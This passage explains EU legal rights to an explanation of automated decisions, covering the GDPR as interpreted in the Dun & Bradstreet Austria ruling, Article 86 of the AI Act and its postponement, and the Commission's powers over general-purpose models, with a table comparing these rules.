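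The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals more. It entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision is fully automated and has serious effects. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

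The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If the company says the information would reveal trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

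The court also said that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is an example of an adequate explanation, not a requirement in every case. The lender might therefore satisfy the law by telling the applicant with 45 points that one late payment instead of two would have got her the loan. She would know what to change, but she might not know enough to argue that the rule is wrong. Selbst and Barocas note that Wachter and her co-authors, who proposed such counterfactual explanations, conceded that contesting a decision probably requires understanding the logic behind it.

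Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation that also covers cases where a person makes the final decision. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for hiring and personal credit, when a decision significantly affects someone in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

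Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems in these areas, including those on documentation and automatic logs, until December 2027. The postponed part of the Act includes the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86 itself, so as of late 2026 it is unclear how much a rejected applicant can demand.

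The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Since August 2025, companies that release new ones have generally had to keep technical documentation, and those with the most capable models must also test them for serious risks. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents. If these aren't enough, or if it suspects a large-scale risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Its evaluations aren't limited to black-box queries, because it can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

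This table classifies these rules and two others that the sources above discuss: the American requirement that lenders give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and the GDPR's requirement that organisations assess risky data processing in advance.

| Rule | What it mainly demands | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Test results | The public |
| American credit law | An explanation | The rejected applicant |
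| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | An explanation | The person affected |
| GDPR impact assessments | Records | The organisation itself, and regulators if the risk is high |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation | The person affected |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Records and test results | Mainly regulators |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Records and test results | Mainly the Commission |

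None of these rules lets a rejected applicant test the model with her own matched pair. She can ask the lender what would have changed the decision, but she has to rely on a regulator or a court to check the answer.
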